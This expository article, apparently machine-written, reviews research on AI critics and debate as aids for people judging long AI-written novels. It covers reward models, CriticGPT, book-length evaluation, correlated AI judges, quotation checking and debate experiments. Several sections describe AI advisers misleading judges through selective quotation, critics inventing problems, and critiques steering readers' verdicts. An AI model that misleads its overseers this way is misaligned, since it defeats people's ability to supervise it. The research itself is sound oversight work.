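# AI-written critiques as aids to human judgment of long fiction

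## What critique-assisted judging of long fiction is

In critique-assisted judging, an AI model (the critic) comments on a text, and a person (the reader) sees those comments before giving their own verdict. The comments, called a critique, name faults and merits and point to the passages concerned. The practice comes from research on training AI systems, where developers need people to rate what the systems produce. Researchers have tried it mainly on short texts and computer code, which are easier cases than novels.

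Suppose a reader has to decide which of two AI-written novels is better, and each runs to about 90,000 words. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute. At that rate, each novel takes about 5.8 hours, and the two together take more than eleven. Paid readers may take longer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project, labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read one full book. Some of those books were very long, so the figure doesn't measure reading speed, but it suggests that eleven hours is a low estimate for reading both novels.

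A critique could let a reader judge two novels without finishing either, by reading the critique and looking up the passages it cites. It could also help a reader who finishes both novels notice things they would otherwise miss when tired after hours of reading. The first use makes the critique harder to check, because someone who has skipped most of a book has little knowledge of their own to compare with it.

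### How ratings train a writing model

Much of the interest in such help comes from the way developers teach AI models to write. In outline, the training runs as follows.

1. The writing model produces two or more texts in answer to the same request.
2. A reader says which text is better, or gives each a score.
3. Developers collect many such judgments and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a text and returns a number that predicts how well readers would rate it.
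4. The writing model produces a large quantity of new text, the reward model scores it, and a procedure called reinforcement learning adjusts the writing model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely.

Developers then return to the first step, because the improved writing model produces kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on.

Wu and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons, so that the difference between two texts' scores gives the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. If the scores are r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a reader prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The formula doesn't represent the reader's reasons, so a preference based on skimming counts as much as one based on close reading.

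The case for this kind of training in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. That is plausible for fiction, since plenty of people who could not write a good novel can recognise one. But judging novels still takes a lot of time. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of reward models for stories, cites a collection of 43,827 human-labelled preference pairs. If each pair had consisted of two 90,000-word novels, reading them all at 240 words a minute would have taken about 548,000 hours, or some 270 years of full-time work.

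Researchers keep the texts they evaluate short. The stories in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) are about 1,000 words long and take roughly four minutes to read. An expert evaluator critiques and scores a sample of them, and a model turns those judgments into a rubric that a weaker model can apply. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), the reward model uses the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline to judge the next stretch of a story. Its judgment includes a written analysis of coherence, originality and emotional engagement. Critique-assisted judging gives written criticism to a person, whereas both of these papers use it for automatic scoring.

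Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results people lack the time or expertise to judge easily. The usual proposal is to have AI help with the supervision. In a thought experiment, Leike and colleagues imagined training a model to write fantasy novels. The user would have to read each book in full to rate it, so they proposed an assistant that would summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace character development and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, so people could train the assistant first and then rely on it when rating the books. They cautioned that the list of jobs has to be complete, because training can push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. People can at least begin such a list for a computer program, but it is much less clear what a complete list would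 contain for a novel.

### The precedents: summaries and code

The first substantial trial of the idea used summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a critic at OpenAI to find faults in short answers to requests such as "summarize the story's setting". The source texts were short stories, encyclopedia articles and web pages, and those in the main experiment had at most 3,840 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under 3,000 words. Readers had to rate each summary from 1 to 7 and list every fault they could find in it. One group worked without the critic, while the other saw eight of its remarks and could adopt, edit or ignore each one.

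Assisted readers listed about 50% more faults. Most of the faults they listed came straight from the critic, and they edited only 15.3% of the remarks they adopted, so they may have been accepting bad remarks just because the critic offered them. To test this, Saunders and colleagues needed ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the judgment being scored. They asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a fault that was hard to detect, and to record what the fault was. Unassisted readers found these planted flaws 27% of the time and assisted readers 45%, with an uncertainty of about five points on each figure. The people who had planted the flaws also checked the readers' other remarks, and judged nearly the same share valid with assistance (71%) as without (73%).

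Assistance did not save time. OpenAI's short account of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that the task was not hard, since a person can evaluate such a summary in about ten minutes. The result therefore supports using critiques to improve judgment but has little bearing on using them to speed it up.

An appendix to the same study is more relevant to a reader comparing two novels. Before settling on fault-finding, Saunders and colleagues tried assisting people who were choosing the better of two answers, and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as ground truth. The assistance made comparisons faster. Human-written remarks also made them measurably more accurate, but the gain from model-written remarks was small and within the noise. The team dropped the design because detecting any effect took too much labelling. The well-known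 figures all measure whether people find more faults, which is a separate achievement from choosing better.

Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 they trained to point out errors in programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into working answers and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code, taking about fifty minutes per example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Reviewers who started from its critique and corrected it wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented problems than the critic produced by itself. Invented problems remained common, and McAleese and colleagues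 warned that they could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

Both teams could count flaws because someone had inserted and recorded them, and because the flaws were of a kind nobody disputes. If a summary has soldiers arresting the mother when in the text they arrest the father, anyone with the passage can confirm the error in a minute. Similarly, CriticGPT's evaluators agreed more closely about the merits of a critique when they had a written description of the bug.

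### What changes with a novel

A 90,000-word novel is about thirty times as long as the longest texts in the summary experiment. Length makes a critic's help more valuable but also harder to check. Suppose one criticism is that the heroine's motive for leaving home in the last chapter contradicts what she told her brother in the fourth. To verify it, the reader has to find both passages and be sure that nothing in between explains the change. McAleese and colleagues did not study even the equivalent problem in code, a single bug spread over many lines, and the programs they used were typically quite short.

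Many of a novel's virtues do not belong to any single passage. Wu and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they trained a model to summarise books by summarising small sections and then summarising the summaries. Readers could supervise each step quickly without having read the book, which reduced the labour of a single judgment more than fiftyfold. But Wu and colleagues noted that this procedure may lose small details that imply a growing love or resentment. Each detail is too slight to include in a chapter summary, although together they form a main theme. A critique made up of remarks on individual passages runs a similar risk. It is easier to cite a clumsy sentence on page 40 than the slow accumulation that makes a plain sentence on page 300 moving, so a critique may be accurate in every remark and still give a poor picture of the book.

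Some faults in a novel are checkable flaws, which a reader can confirm or rule out from the text. For example, a man who loses his left hand in chapter 3 should not be tying a rope with both hands in chapter 31. Other faults are matters of taste, on which careful readers can differ without either being mistaken, as when one finds the first hundred pages slow and another finds them patient. According to *StoryAlign*, this is what distinguishes writing from mathematics and programming, where a rule can mark an answer right or wrong. Researchers can plant a contradiction in a novel, much as they can plant a false statement in a summary, but they cannot plant dullness that every attentive reader would have to recognise.

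Saunders and colleagues doubted whether critiques make sense as a training signal for strongly subjective tasks, where readers' preferences differ and every text may be open to criticism. They also saw a possible advantage in a strong critic, which could let each reader pick out the remarks that matter to them without having to find every fault unaided. Developers could then adapt a model to that reader's preferences. This seems right for fiction, though it changes the aim from one correct verdict on a book to a better-informed verdict from each reader.

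### Better perception or steering

Suppose our reader rates the first novel 7 out of 10 after finishing it, then reads the critique and lowers the rating to 5. Either better perception or steering could produce this two-point drop. In the first case, the critique pointed out that the solution to the mystery depends on a letter that burned in chapter 6. The reader had missed this, went back and confirmed it, and now thinks less of the plot. Steering means that the reader's judgment moves toward the critic's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. For example, the critique described the prose as overwritten, and a reader who had been enjoying it deferred to a confident voice.

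Saunders and colleagues reported a change of this ambiguous kind. On summaries written by their model, unassisted readers gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 and assisted readers gave 4.9. The assisted readers may have seen real faults, but reading eight complaints in a row could also have lowered their opinion, especially since the critic was instructed to name a fault even when a summary was perfect. Tests with planted flaws show that assistance improved detection, but not that 4.9 was the fairer rating.

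The CriticGPT study contains a similar case. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training examples, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, they asked people to review the example again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Much of this difference may well come from critiques helping reviewers notice problems. But the critic's output also determined which answers were reviewed again, so the two percentages describe different sets of answers. And because the answers had no planted flaws, we can't tell how many of the lowered ratings were deserved.

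A single critique can also combine perception and steering. If its remarks are all true but all complaints, the reader learns real facts about the book and still ends up with a lopsided view of it. Steering isn't always harmful, since a reader who defers to a critic that happens to be right will give a more accurate rating. A researcher could measure how often that happens if there were ground truth, but matters of taste have none. If the ratings are then used to train a reward model, it learns the critic's preferences as if they were the reader's.

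The obvious remedy is to run the experiment on novels, giving critiques to some readers and not others. A limited search of preprints found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist. Some work addresses parts of the problem. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (2025) presents NovelCritique, a model built to assess whole books, and describes its comments in sample cases as more concrete and less formulaic. This concerns the quality of the critiques, which might still not help readers judge better.

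Other studies use much shorter texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), fifteen avid readers compared human and machine translations of book excerpts of about 8,000 words, less than a tenth of the length of the novel in the example. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared human and AI writing in excerpts of at most 450 words. The stated reason for that length is that a short excerpt isolates the voice, style and quality that a writer must sustain in any longer work. Only a reader of the whole book can judge whether the writer does sustain them.

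## Producing a critique of a whole book

A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens long. Earlier language models could not take in that much text at once, so developers found ways to feed it to them in pieces. Leading models have accepted a million tokens since 2025, according to *Gavel* (2026), a study of how well they summarise long legal cases. The piecemeal methods still matter because a model that accepts a whole book may not use all of it.

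### Four ways to read a novel

Take again the mystery whose solution depends on a letter that burned in chapter 6. Suppose the book has forty chapters, and in chapter 22 the housekeeper mentions, in a single line, that she used to copy out the family's letters. In chapter 38 the detective reads the letter aloud. A hurried reader will see a plot hole, while a careful one will realise the detective must be holding the housekeeper's copy, and may complain only that the author prepared the twist too lightly.

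The simplest method is to give the critic the entire text and ask for a critique. The critic then has all three chapters, but it still has to connect them, and nothing marks the housekeeper's line as important until sixteen chapters later. *Gavel* gives some idea of how much performance drops on longer texts, though it covers court documents and not fiction. Summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 10% lower on cases of 512,000 tokens than on cases of 32,000. A critic that misses the connection may report a false plot hole, or offer only a remark about clever twists that would fit any mystery.

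Alternatively, the critic can judge each chapter separately, with a plot summary of the earlier ones for context, and a program can average the scores. Every page then gets a close reading. But the critic reads chapter 22 as a scene of household routine, because it hasn't read the later chapters that show why the line matters. By chapter 38, it depends on the summary, and if that includes the fire but not the copying, the critic will report a plot hole that doesn't exist. Averaging also gives each of forty chapters only 2.5% of the total score, so a mystery that fails in its last chapter loses very little.

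A third method has the critic keep a running verdict and revise it after every chapter, as a reader might. Early verdicts can stick, however. Dingyi Yang and Qin Jin compared these methods in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* and noticed that a model that had judged the early chapters favorably barely changed its verdict when later ones had problems. Unfavorable early verdicts lasted too. After praising the plot for 37 chapters, such a critic may pass over the letter whether or not it is a flaw.

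The last method condenses the book first and judges the condensed version. Yang and Jin's condensed version consisted of a plot summary of at most 1,000 words, character profiles and some excerpts to show the style. A model rewrote the summary after each chapter, so the housekeeper's line would probably be lost during the fifteen or so rewrites before it became useful. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared summaries of 150 novels by models and by people, and found that the models' summaries were more general and focused disproportionately on endings. Such a summary would keep the detective's triumph in chapter 38 but lose the clue that makes it fair. It may also contain mistakes that the critic has no way of noticing. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of error detection in novel summaries, points out that catching them requires comparison across chapters.

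A critic can recover some lost detail by searching the full text. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about complete novels, tests this method among others. In the example, a search for "letter" would find the line in chapter 22, but the critic would run that search only if something had prompted it to doubt the ending.

Testing a model on famous books hides all these weaknesses, because it may have seen the books, and much commentary on them, during training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) had two models summarise well-known works both from the full text and from memory. Summaries from the text were better overall, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, those from memory were often better. A fair test of a critic therefore needs books the model has never seen.

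### How the methods compared on new novels

Yang and Jin built such a test, LongStoryEval, from 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. The books average 121,000 tokens, and the longest has 397,000. They collected each book's average rating and a total of about 340,000 written reviews from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books from one to five stars. A model sorted the points in each review under eight headings: plot, characters, writing, themes, world-building, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met expectations.

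They set aside 150 books for testing and asked several models to score them by each method. They measured success with Kendall's correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the model and the readers order every pair of books the same way, 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and −1 if they always disagree. The table gives the results for two of the models, with the cost of five rounds of scoring by GPT-4o.

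| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 | Cost (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 0.048 | not given |
| Chapter by chapter, averaged | 0.152 | 0.151 | $416 |
| Running verdict | 0.109 | 0.116 | $499 |
| From a summary | 0.134 | 0.144 | $94 |

All of these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.15 means that the model picks the higher-rated of two books about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 150 books, a correlation can easily shift by 0.05 by chance, so the gap between chapter-by-chapter and summary-based judging is little evidence that one is better, and using the summary costs far less. The poor result for reading the whole book at once may also be out of date, because both models are from the 2024 generation and even the books that fit took up most of their context windows.

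NovelCritique, the model that Yang and Jin trained for the purpose, did much better. They started from Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books. Although it works from summaries, its scores reached a correlation of 0.277, which means they put about 64% of pairs in the right order. It probably did better because it had learned how Goodreads reviewers react, and the general models had no such training. It also receives each book's title, genre and premise, so some of its success may come from knowing which kinds of book get high ratings. Yang and Jin tested the effect of cleaning and rebalancing the reviews, but that test doesn't show how much.

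Predicting a rating is also different from writing a useful critique. One of the sample critiques concerns *Mind Games*, a thriller that readers rated 4.35 on average. Under "plot and structure", NovelCritique summarizes the story, from the murder of the heroine's parents to her move to Kentucky, and gives a score of 4.5 without evaluating the plot. The score is close to the readers' average, but the text would not help someone judge the book.

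Yang and Jin also examined which aspects matter most to readers. Goodreads has no separate ratings for plot or style, so they measured how well a model's score for each aspect predicted the overall rating. Among the qualities of the book itself, plot and characters were the best predictors, followed by themes, then writing and world-building. The three headings about the reader's experience (emotional impact, enjoyment and expectations) were all strong predictors.

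I would not conclude that prose matters little.

The method cannot separate how much readers care about an aspect from how well the model judges it. GPT-4o's scores for writing correlated at 0.102 with readers' ratings when it read the chapters, but at only 0.045 with the same readers' ratings when it worked from a summary and a few excerpts. NovelCritique's correlation for writing (0.241) was close to its correlation for plot (0.271).

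### What an average online rating can stand for

Averaging many ratings largely cancels out individual moods and grudges, but it is less clear what the result measures. People mostly rate books they chose to read, so a romance with 4.3 stars and a war novel with 3.8 have pleased different groups of readers to different degrees. The numbers don't show which book is better, or which one a reader of both would prefer. An average also hides disagreement, because a book gets three stars whether every reader gives it three or half give it one and half give it five.

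Written reviews are even less representative. Yang and Jin found that 31% of one-star ratings came with a review, compared with 17% of three-star ratings and 22% of five-star ratings. Before training NovelCritique, they discarded surplus reviews so that the reviews of each book matched the distribution of its ratings. They also adjusted for reviewers who are habitually harsh or generous.

The average is therefore a reasonable proxy for how well a book satisfies the people who pick it up. It is not a reliable test for checkable flaws, since thousands of people can love a mystery with a plot hole, and it cannot settle questions of taste for an individual reader. NovelCritique's result is good evidence that a model can learn to predict popularity, but not that the model's individual remarks are true.

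### Whether more critics see more

Using several critics can broaden a critique. *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024) describes an early system that does this to improve story outlines. Three critics each propose a change, one focusing on theme and setting, one on structure and one on the ending. Each has a persona with expertise suited to the story. A fourth model, the leader, ranks the proposals and applies the best one. After three rounds, an evaluator picks the strongest version of the outline.

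Human judges compared 300 of these outlines with outlines from an older system. They judged the new ones creative in 84% of comparisons and the old ones in 57%. Coherence also improved. In Bae and Kim's examples, critics without personas made general suggestions, such as adding more points of view. When all three critics shared one criterion, they changed the setting but not the order of events. Further rounds made the outlines more creative but less coherent.

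These results measure improvement in short outlines written by a 2024-era system, so they don't show that three critics notice more in a finished novel. Later work has focused more on having the models work separately. In *LLM Review* (2026), models criticize each other's stories but revise independently, to keep the stories from becoming alike.

Whether additional critics contribute anything independent depends on whether one wants their verdicts or their remarks. Additional verdicts contribute little when the judges tend to make the same errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine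 models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges, and the best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

More capable models don't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one standard test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Neither study used fiction, and neither the formula nor the data can define what counts as an error in a matter of taste. Still, three AI critics who all find the middle of a novel slow should count for little more than one.

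The evidence on how to choose a more varied panel is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data for online shops and found that their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This suggests that a different model adds more variety than a different prompt. But Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but did not reliably improve its vote. The mixed panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one set of comparisons and more accurate on another.

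A second critic can be useful by noticing one thing that the first one missed. The best evidence comes from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had made about a paper, and three together raised 46.3%. If each reviewer had an independent 26.9% chance of raising any given point, three would have covered about 61%. Some of the shortfall is expected because some points are easier to spot than others. The added reviewers made new observations but also repeated a good deal.

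Reviews seem to repeat each other more when AI writes them. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the latest years, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. Running one model several times may add even less. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a subjective task like judging fiction, asking for three critiques of each of 1,227 photographs. The models repeated themselves from one critique to the next, whereas human critics varied.

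### Merging reviews, and reasoning before reviewing

Once there are several critics, someone has to combine their remarks. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) warn about having a model do this. They assembled 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, most of them written by a model, and paired each with a review based on the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW). In the original test, experts answer fourteen yes-or-no questions about a story's creativity. Liu and colleagues turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10.

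Models did all the labelling. Three of them scored every story on each of the fourteen tests and explained their scores. Liu and colleagues dropped one of the three, which had given a 10 in 93% of cases. Another model then merged the comments from the remaining two, whose scores agreed only weakly.

Another model checked 700 comments against the stories they described. It found that 91.2% of one reviewer's comments and 82.8% of the other's were fully consistent with the story, compared with 72.9% of the merged comments. The merging model introduced claims that the story doesn't support when it reconciled partly conflicting remarks. This favours Bae and Kim's approach, in which the leader selects a remark without rewording it.

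Liu and colleagues then used the data to train three small models to write such reviews. One version of each model learned to produce the scores and comments directly, and the other learned to write out reasoning first. That reasoning came from the original reviewers' comments. The versions that reasoned first did worse. They completed between 86% and 91% of their reviews, while the versions without reasoning completed practically all of them.

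In nearly nine out of ten failures, the model got stuck repeating itself and never reached the review. It would write a sensible sentence about the story's pacing, then repeat it several hundred times. Almost all the loops began on three tests that require a list, especially the one on narrative pacing, where the reviewer has to find every scene that compresses or stretches time. The training data contained almost no repetition of this kind, so the models hadn't copied it. In one experiment, adding randomness to the choice of words reduced the loops from 14.5% to 4.5% of stories but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

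When a model trained to reason did finish, its scores matched the labels better than when the researchers switched its reasoning off, though the version that had never learned to reason was still slightly closer on average. Other models produced those labels, and the study has no human judgments to compare them with. The experiment also covers only models of four to eight billion parameters and stories less than a tenth the length of a novel. The results are a reason to test whether a critic finishes its work, especially when the task is to list every instance of something, but they are not a general case against reasoning.

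### A specification for a usable critique

Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of text, so the details below are starting points for someone commissioning critiques of novels.

- The critique should state its scope: whether the critic had the full text, separate chapters or a summary. A critic that saw only excerpts should not pass judgment on the prose of the whole book. It also helps to separate remarks on the whole story, on chapters and on sentences, as *From Personas to Plot* (2026) does for stories of up to 100 pages. Otherwise, complaints about sentences can crowd out everything else.
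- About ten remarks is a sensible limit. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per scientific paper and human reviewers 11. The model covered more of the human reviewers' concerns, but most of that advantage disappeared after an adjustment for length. A long list takes time to check and leaves the reader to work out what matters.
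- The most serious remarks should come first. For a judge, a serious fault is one that should change the verdict on the book, which is not always the fault that an editor would fix first.
- Every remark needs a location, with the chapter and a short quotation that software can match to the text. A remark about a contradiction needs both places, and a remark about slow development may need several.
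- Merits deserve the same treatment as faults. Yang and Jin found that models tended to dwell on strengths, but became excessively critical when asked for both advantages and disadvantages. A fixed quota of complaints would make this worse, so the critic must be free to report that it found no serious fault.
- The critic should state how sure it is, and whether a remark concerns a checkable flaw or a matter of taste. Where several critics disagree, the critique should show the disagreement, much as *DramaGrow* (2026), a test of AI judges on serial drama, keeps split votes in its human panel separate from clear majorities. It should also warn that the list is probably incomplete, because critics tend to miss faults in long texts.

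A remark about the burned letter that meets these requirements might read: "This is a minor issue. In chapter 38 the detective reads out a letter that burned in chapter 6. The housekeeper's line in chapter 22 about copying letters explains how he could have a copy, so the plot is consistent. Whether one line is enough preparation is a matter of taste."

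## Tying each criticism to quotations a reader can check

Consider again the man who loses his left hand in chapter 3 but ties a rope with both hands in chapter 31, and call him Tom. A reader can check a remark about this quickly if the critic gives four things:

- the claim: Tom has two hands in chapter 31, although he lost one in chapter 3
- the exact quotations: "They took off his left hand at the wrist" and "Tom tied the rope with both hands"
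- their locations, by chapter and paragraph
- the inference: a lost hand does not grow back, so the later sentence is a mistake unless something in between explains it.

Stating the inference separately allows the reader to accept both quotations and still reject the conclusion.

Software can check the quotations before anyone reads them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which AI models argued about short stories and a simple program checked their quotations. The program removes punctuation from the quotation and the story, converts both to lower case and looks for an exact match. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't.

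Quotations from a novel need a few more precautions. A phrase like "he said nothing" may occur thirty times, so the program should also confirm that the quotation comes from the chapter the critic cites. The critic should quote two fragments separately rather than join them with an ellipsis, because the omitted words may include a "not". A program that ignores punctuation cannot tell "Tom was dead?" from "Tom was dead", so the reader should see the sentence as it appears in the novel.

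The reader then reads the pages around each quotation. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) built a tool that scrolls the story to a quoted passage and highlights it when the reader clicks the quotation. Checking the remark about Tom requires reading both scenes, which would take about eight minutes at 260 words a minute if each is 1,000 words long.

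It takes longer to make sure that nothing between the two scenes explains the change. In a 90,000-word novel with forty chapters of equal length, chapters 4 to 30 come to about 61,000 words, or nearly four hours of reading. Searching those chapters for "Tom" near "hand", "hook" or "wrist" is a reasonable substitute, though it could miss an explanation that uses different words.

### What a matching quotation leaves open

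A match proves only that the words are in the book. The remark can still be wrong, as the table shows.

| Failure | How it could happen with Tom | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | No sentence in the novel has Tom tying a rope with both hands | The software finds no match |
| Real quotation out of context | Tom ties the rope in a dream | Read the surrounding pages |
| Real quotation that does not support the claim | The sentence is "Tom made the rope fast", which a man can do with one hand | Compare the words with the claim |
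| Selective quotation | The critic leaves out chapter 12, where a smith makes Tom an iron hand | Search the rest of the book |

String matching catches only invented quotations, which may be the least important failure with a strong model. Khan and colleagues found that weaker models invented more quotations and that GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model they tested, mostly quoted accurately.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a real quotation that fails to support a claim. In one story, an alien ship has trapped some human passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly wants. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for the two answers both quoted the ship's plea that its masters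 "will be displeased" if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer reasoned that masters who want their captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters, but the quotation doesn't mention bounty hunters.

Selective quotation is harder to detect, because the critic leaves out the evidence against the claim, and a person who hasn't read the story can't tell whether any exists. Khan and colleagues studied it in a setup called consultancy, where an adviser who has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge has not read the story and can only ask the adviser questions. In 74% of the cases where judges chose wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. The advisers had quoted passages that seemed to fit and avoided those that would have refuted their answer.

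An AI critic can quote selectively by accident, for instance because it worked from a summary that omits a detail such as the iron hand. One remedy is to give a second model the full text and ask it only for passages that count against the criticism, though that model may also miss something. Khan and colleagues had pairs of models argue for opposite answers, and in 67% of the cases where the judge chose wrongly, the model defending the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. If a criticism could change the verdict on the book, the reader should therefore also search the text for contrary passages.

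### Faults that no single passage shows

Quotations can't support every true statement about a story. For example, the writer who defended the right answer about the alien ship pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a reader can confirm only by searching the whole text. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of wrong decisions after debates, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14%, it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. The problem is probably more common with novels, because these debates were about short stories and the researchers had already removed ambiguous questions.

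If the critic complains that the heroine never grieves for her sister, the best evidence is a list of every later mention of the sister, with each passage available for the reader to open. A search for the sister's name misses references such as "she" and "my poor girl", as well as grief that the author expresses indirectly, for example by having the heroine avoid a certain room. If the list is short and contains no sign of grief, the criticism is plausible but not certain.

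A chapter-by-chapter count supports a criticism of pacing better than a quoted paragraph, which can show only that the paragraph itself is dull. The critic could list each chapter's length, how much time passes in it, and how many events change what a character knows or wants. If chapters 14 to 21 contain 18,000 words and one such event, while the eight chapters before them contain nine, the reader can see what the critic means by a slow middle. It isn't always obvious what qualifies as an event, so the reader should recount a chapter or two. Whether the slowness is a fault remains a matter of taste.

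Cumulative effects are the hardest to document. If a critic praises the way two brothers slowly come to trust each other, a sample of scenes is more useful than quotations. The critic or a program can list every scene with both brothers and select five by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in each fifth of the book. Reading five scenes of about 1,000 words each takes about 19 minutes. The fixed rule keeps the critic from choosing the scenes that best fit its claim. Even a fair sample can show only that the brothers behave differently by the end. Whether the change is moving depends on everything in between, so the critic should say that the evidence is partial.

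### Experiments on short stories

Four experiments tested whether arguments with quotations help people answer questions about a story they have not read or have only skimmed. The experiments were based on debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less decides who is right. Researchers hoped people could supervise AI systems this way, because each adviser has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

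All four used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The people answering, whom the researchers call judges, chose between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would be right about half the time.

In two experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges had limited time with the story. In the single-turn experiment, professional writers read each story and wrote a short argument for one of the answers, supported by one to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, even if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. The arguments did not help, possibly because the two writers had not responded to each other. The two-turn experiment therefore added a rebuttal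 to each argument. It also allowed up to five minutes per judgment and let judges decline to answer. The arguments and rebuttals still did not help.

In the later experiments, judges could see the story only through quotations. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. They argued in writing over several rounds, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. On average, a debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen drafts, and another copy of it picked the most persuasive. Both teams compared debate with consultancy.

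| Experiment | Access to the story | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 63–70%; with quotations 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | up to 5 minutes | with quotations 75% | 72–73% |
| Michael and colleagues | quotations only | not tested | debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | quotations only | 60% | debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

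The single-turn ranges cover three groups of questions. The two-turn figures come from the version with a weak incentive to decline, and they count declined questions as not correct. For comparison, people who read the full stories without a time limit answered about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions correctly.

### Why only the later experiments found a benefit

Access to the story probably explains much of the difference. The judges in the early experiments could look up a quotation and read on from there, so they gained less from an argument. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story and had to rely on the arguments. Without that help, they saw only the question and the two answers and scored 60%, so the rise to 88% is an improvement on little more than guesswork.

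Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same pattern with AI judges instead of human ones. On reading tasks that included QuALITY, judges who saw a debate gave better answers than judges who had neither the debate nor the text, but not better answers than judges who had the text.

However, the later experiments also differed in other ways. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate, which gave them a chance to learn. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. Skilled debaters also mattered. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%), and 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates was repetition. No experiment varied these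 factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

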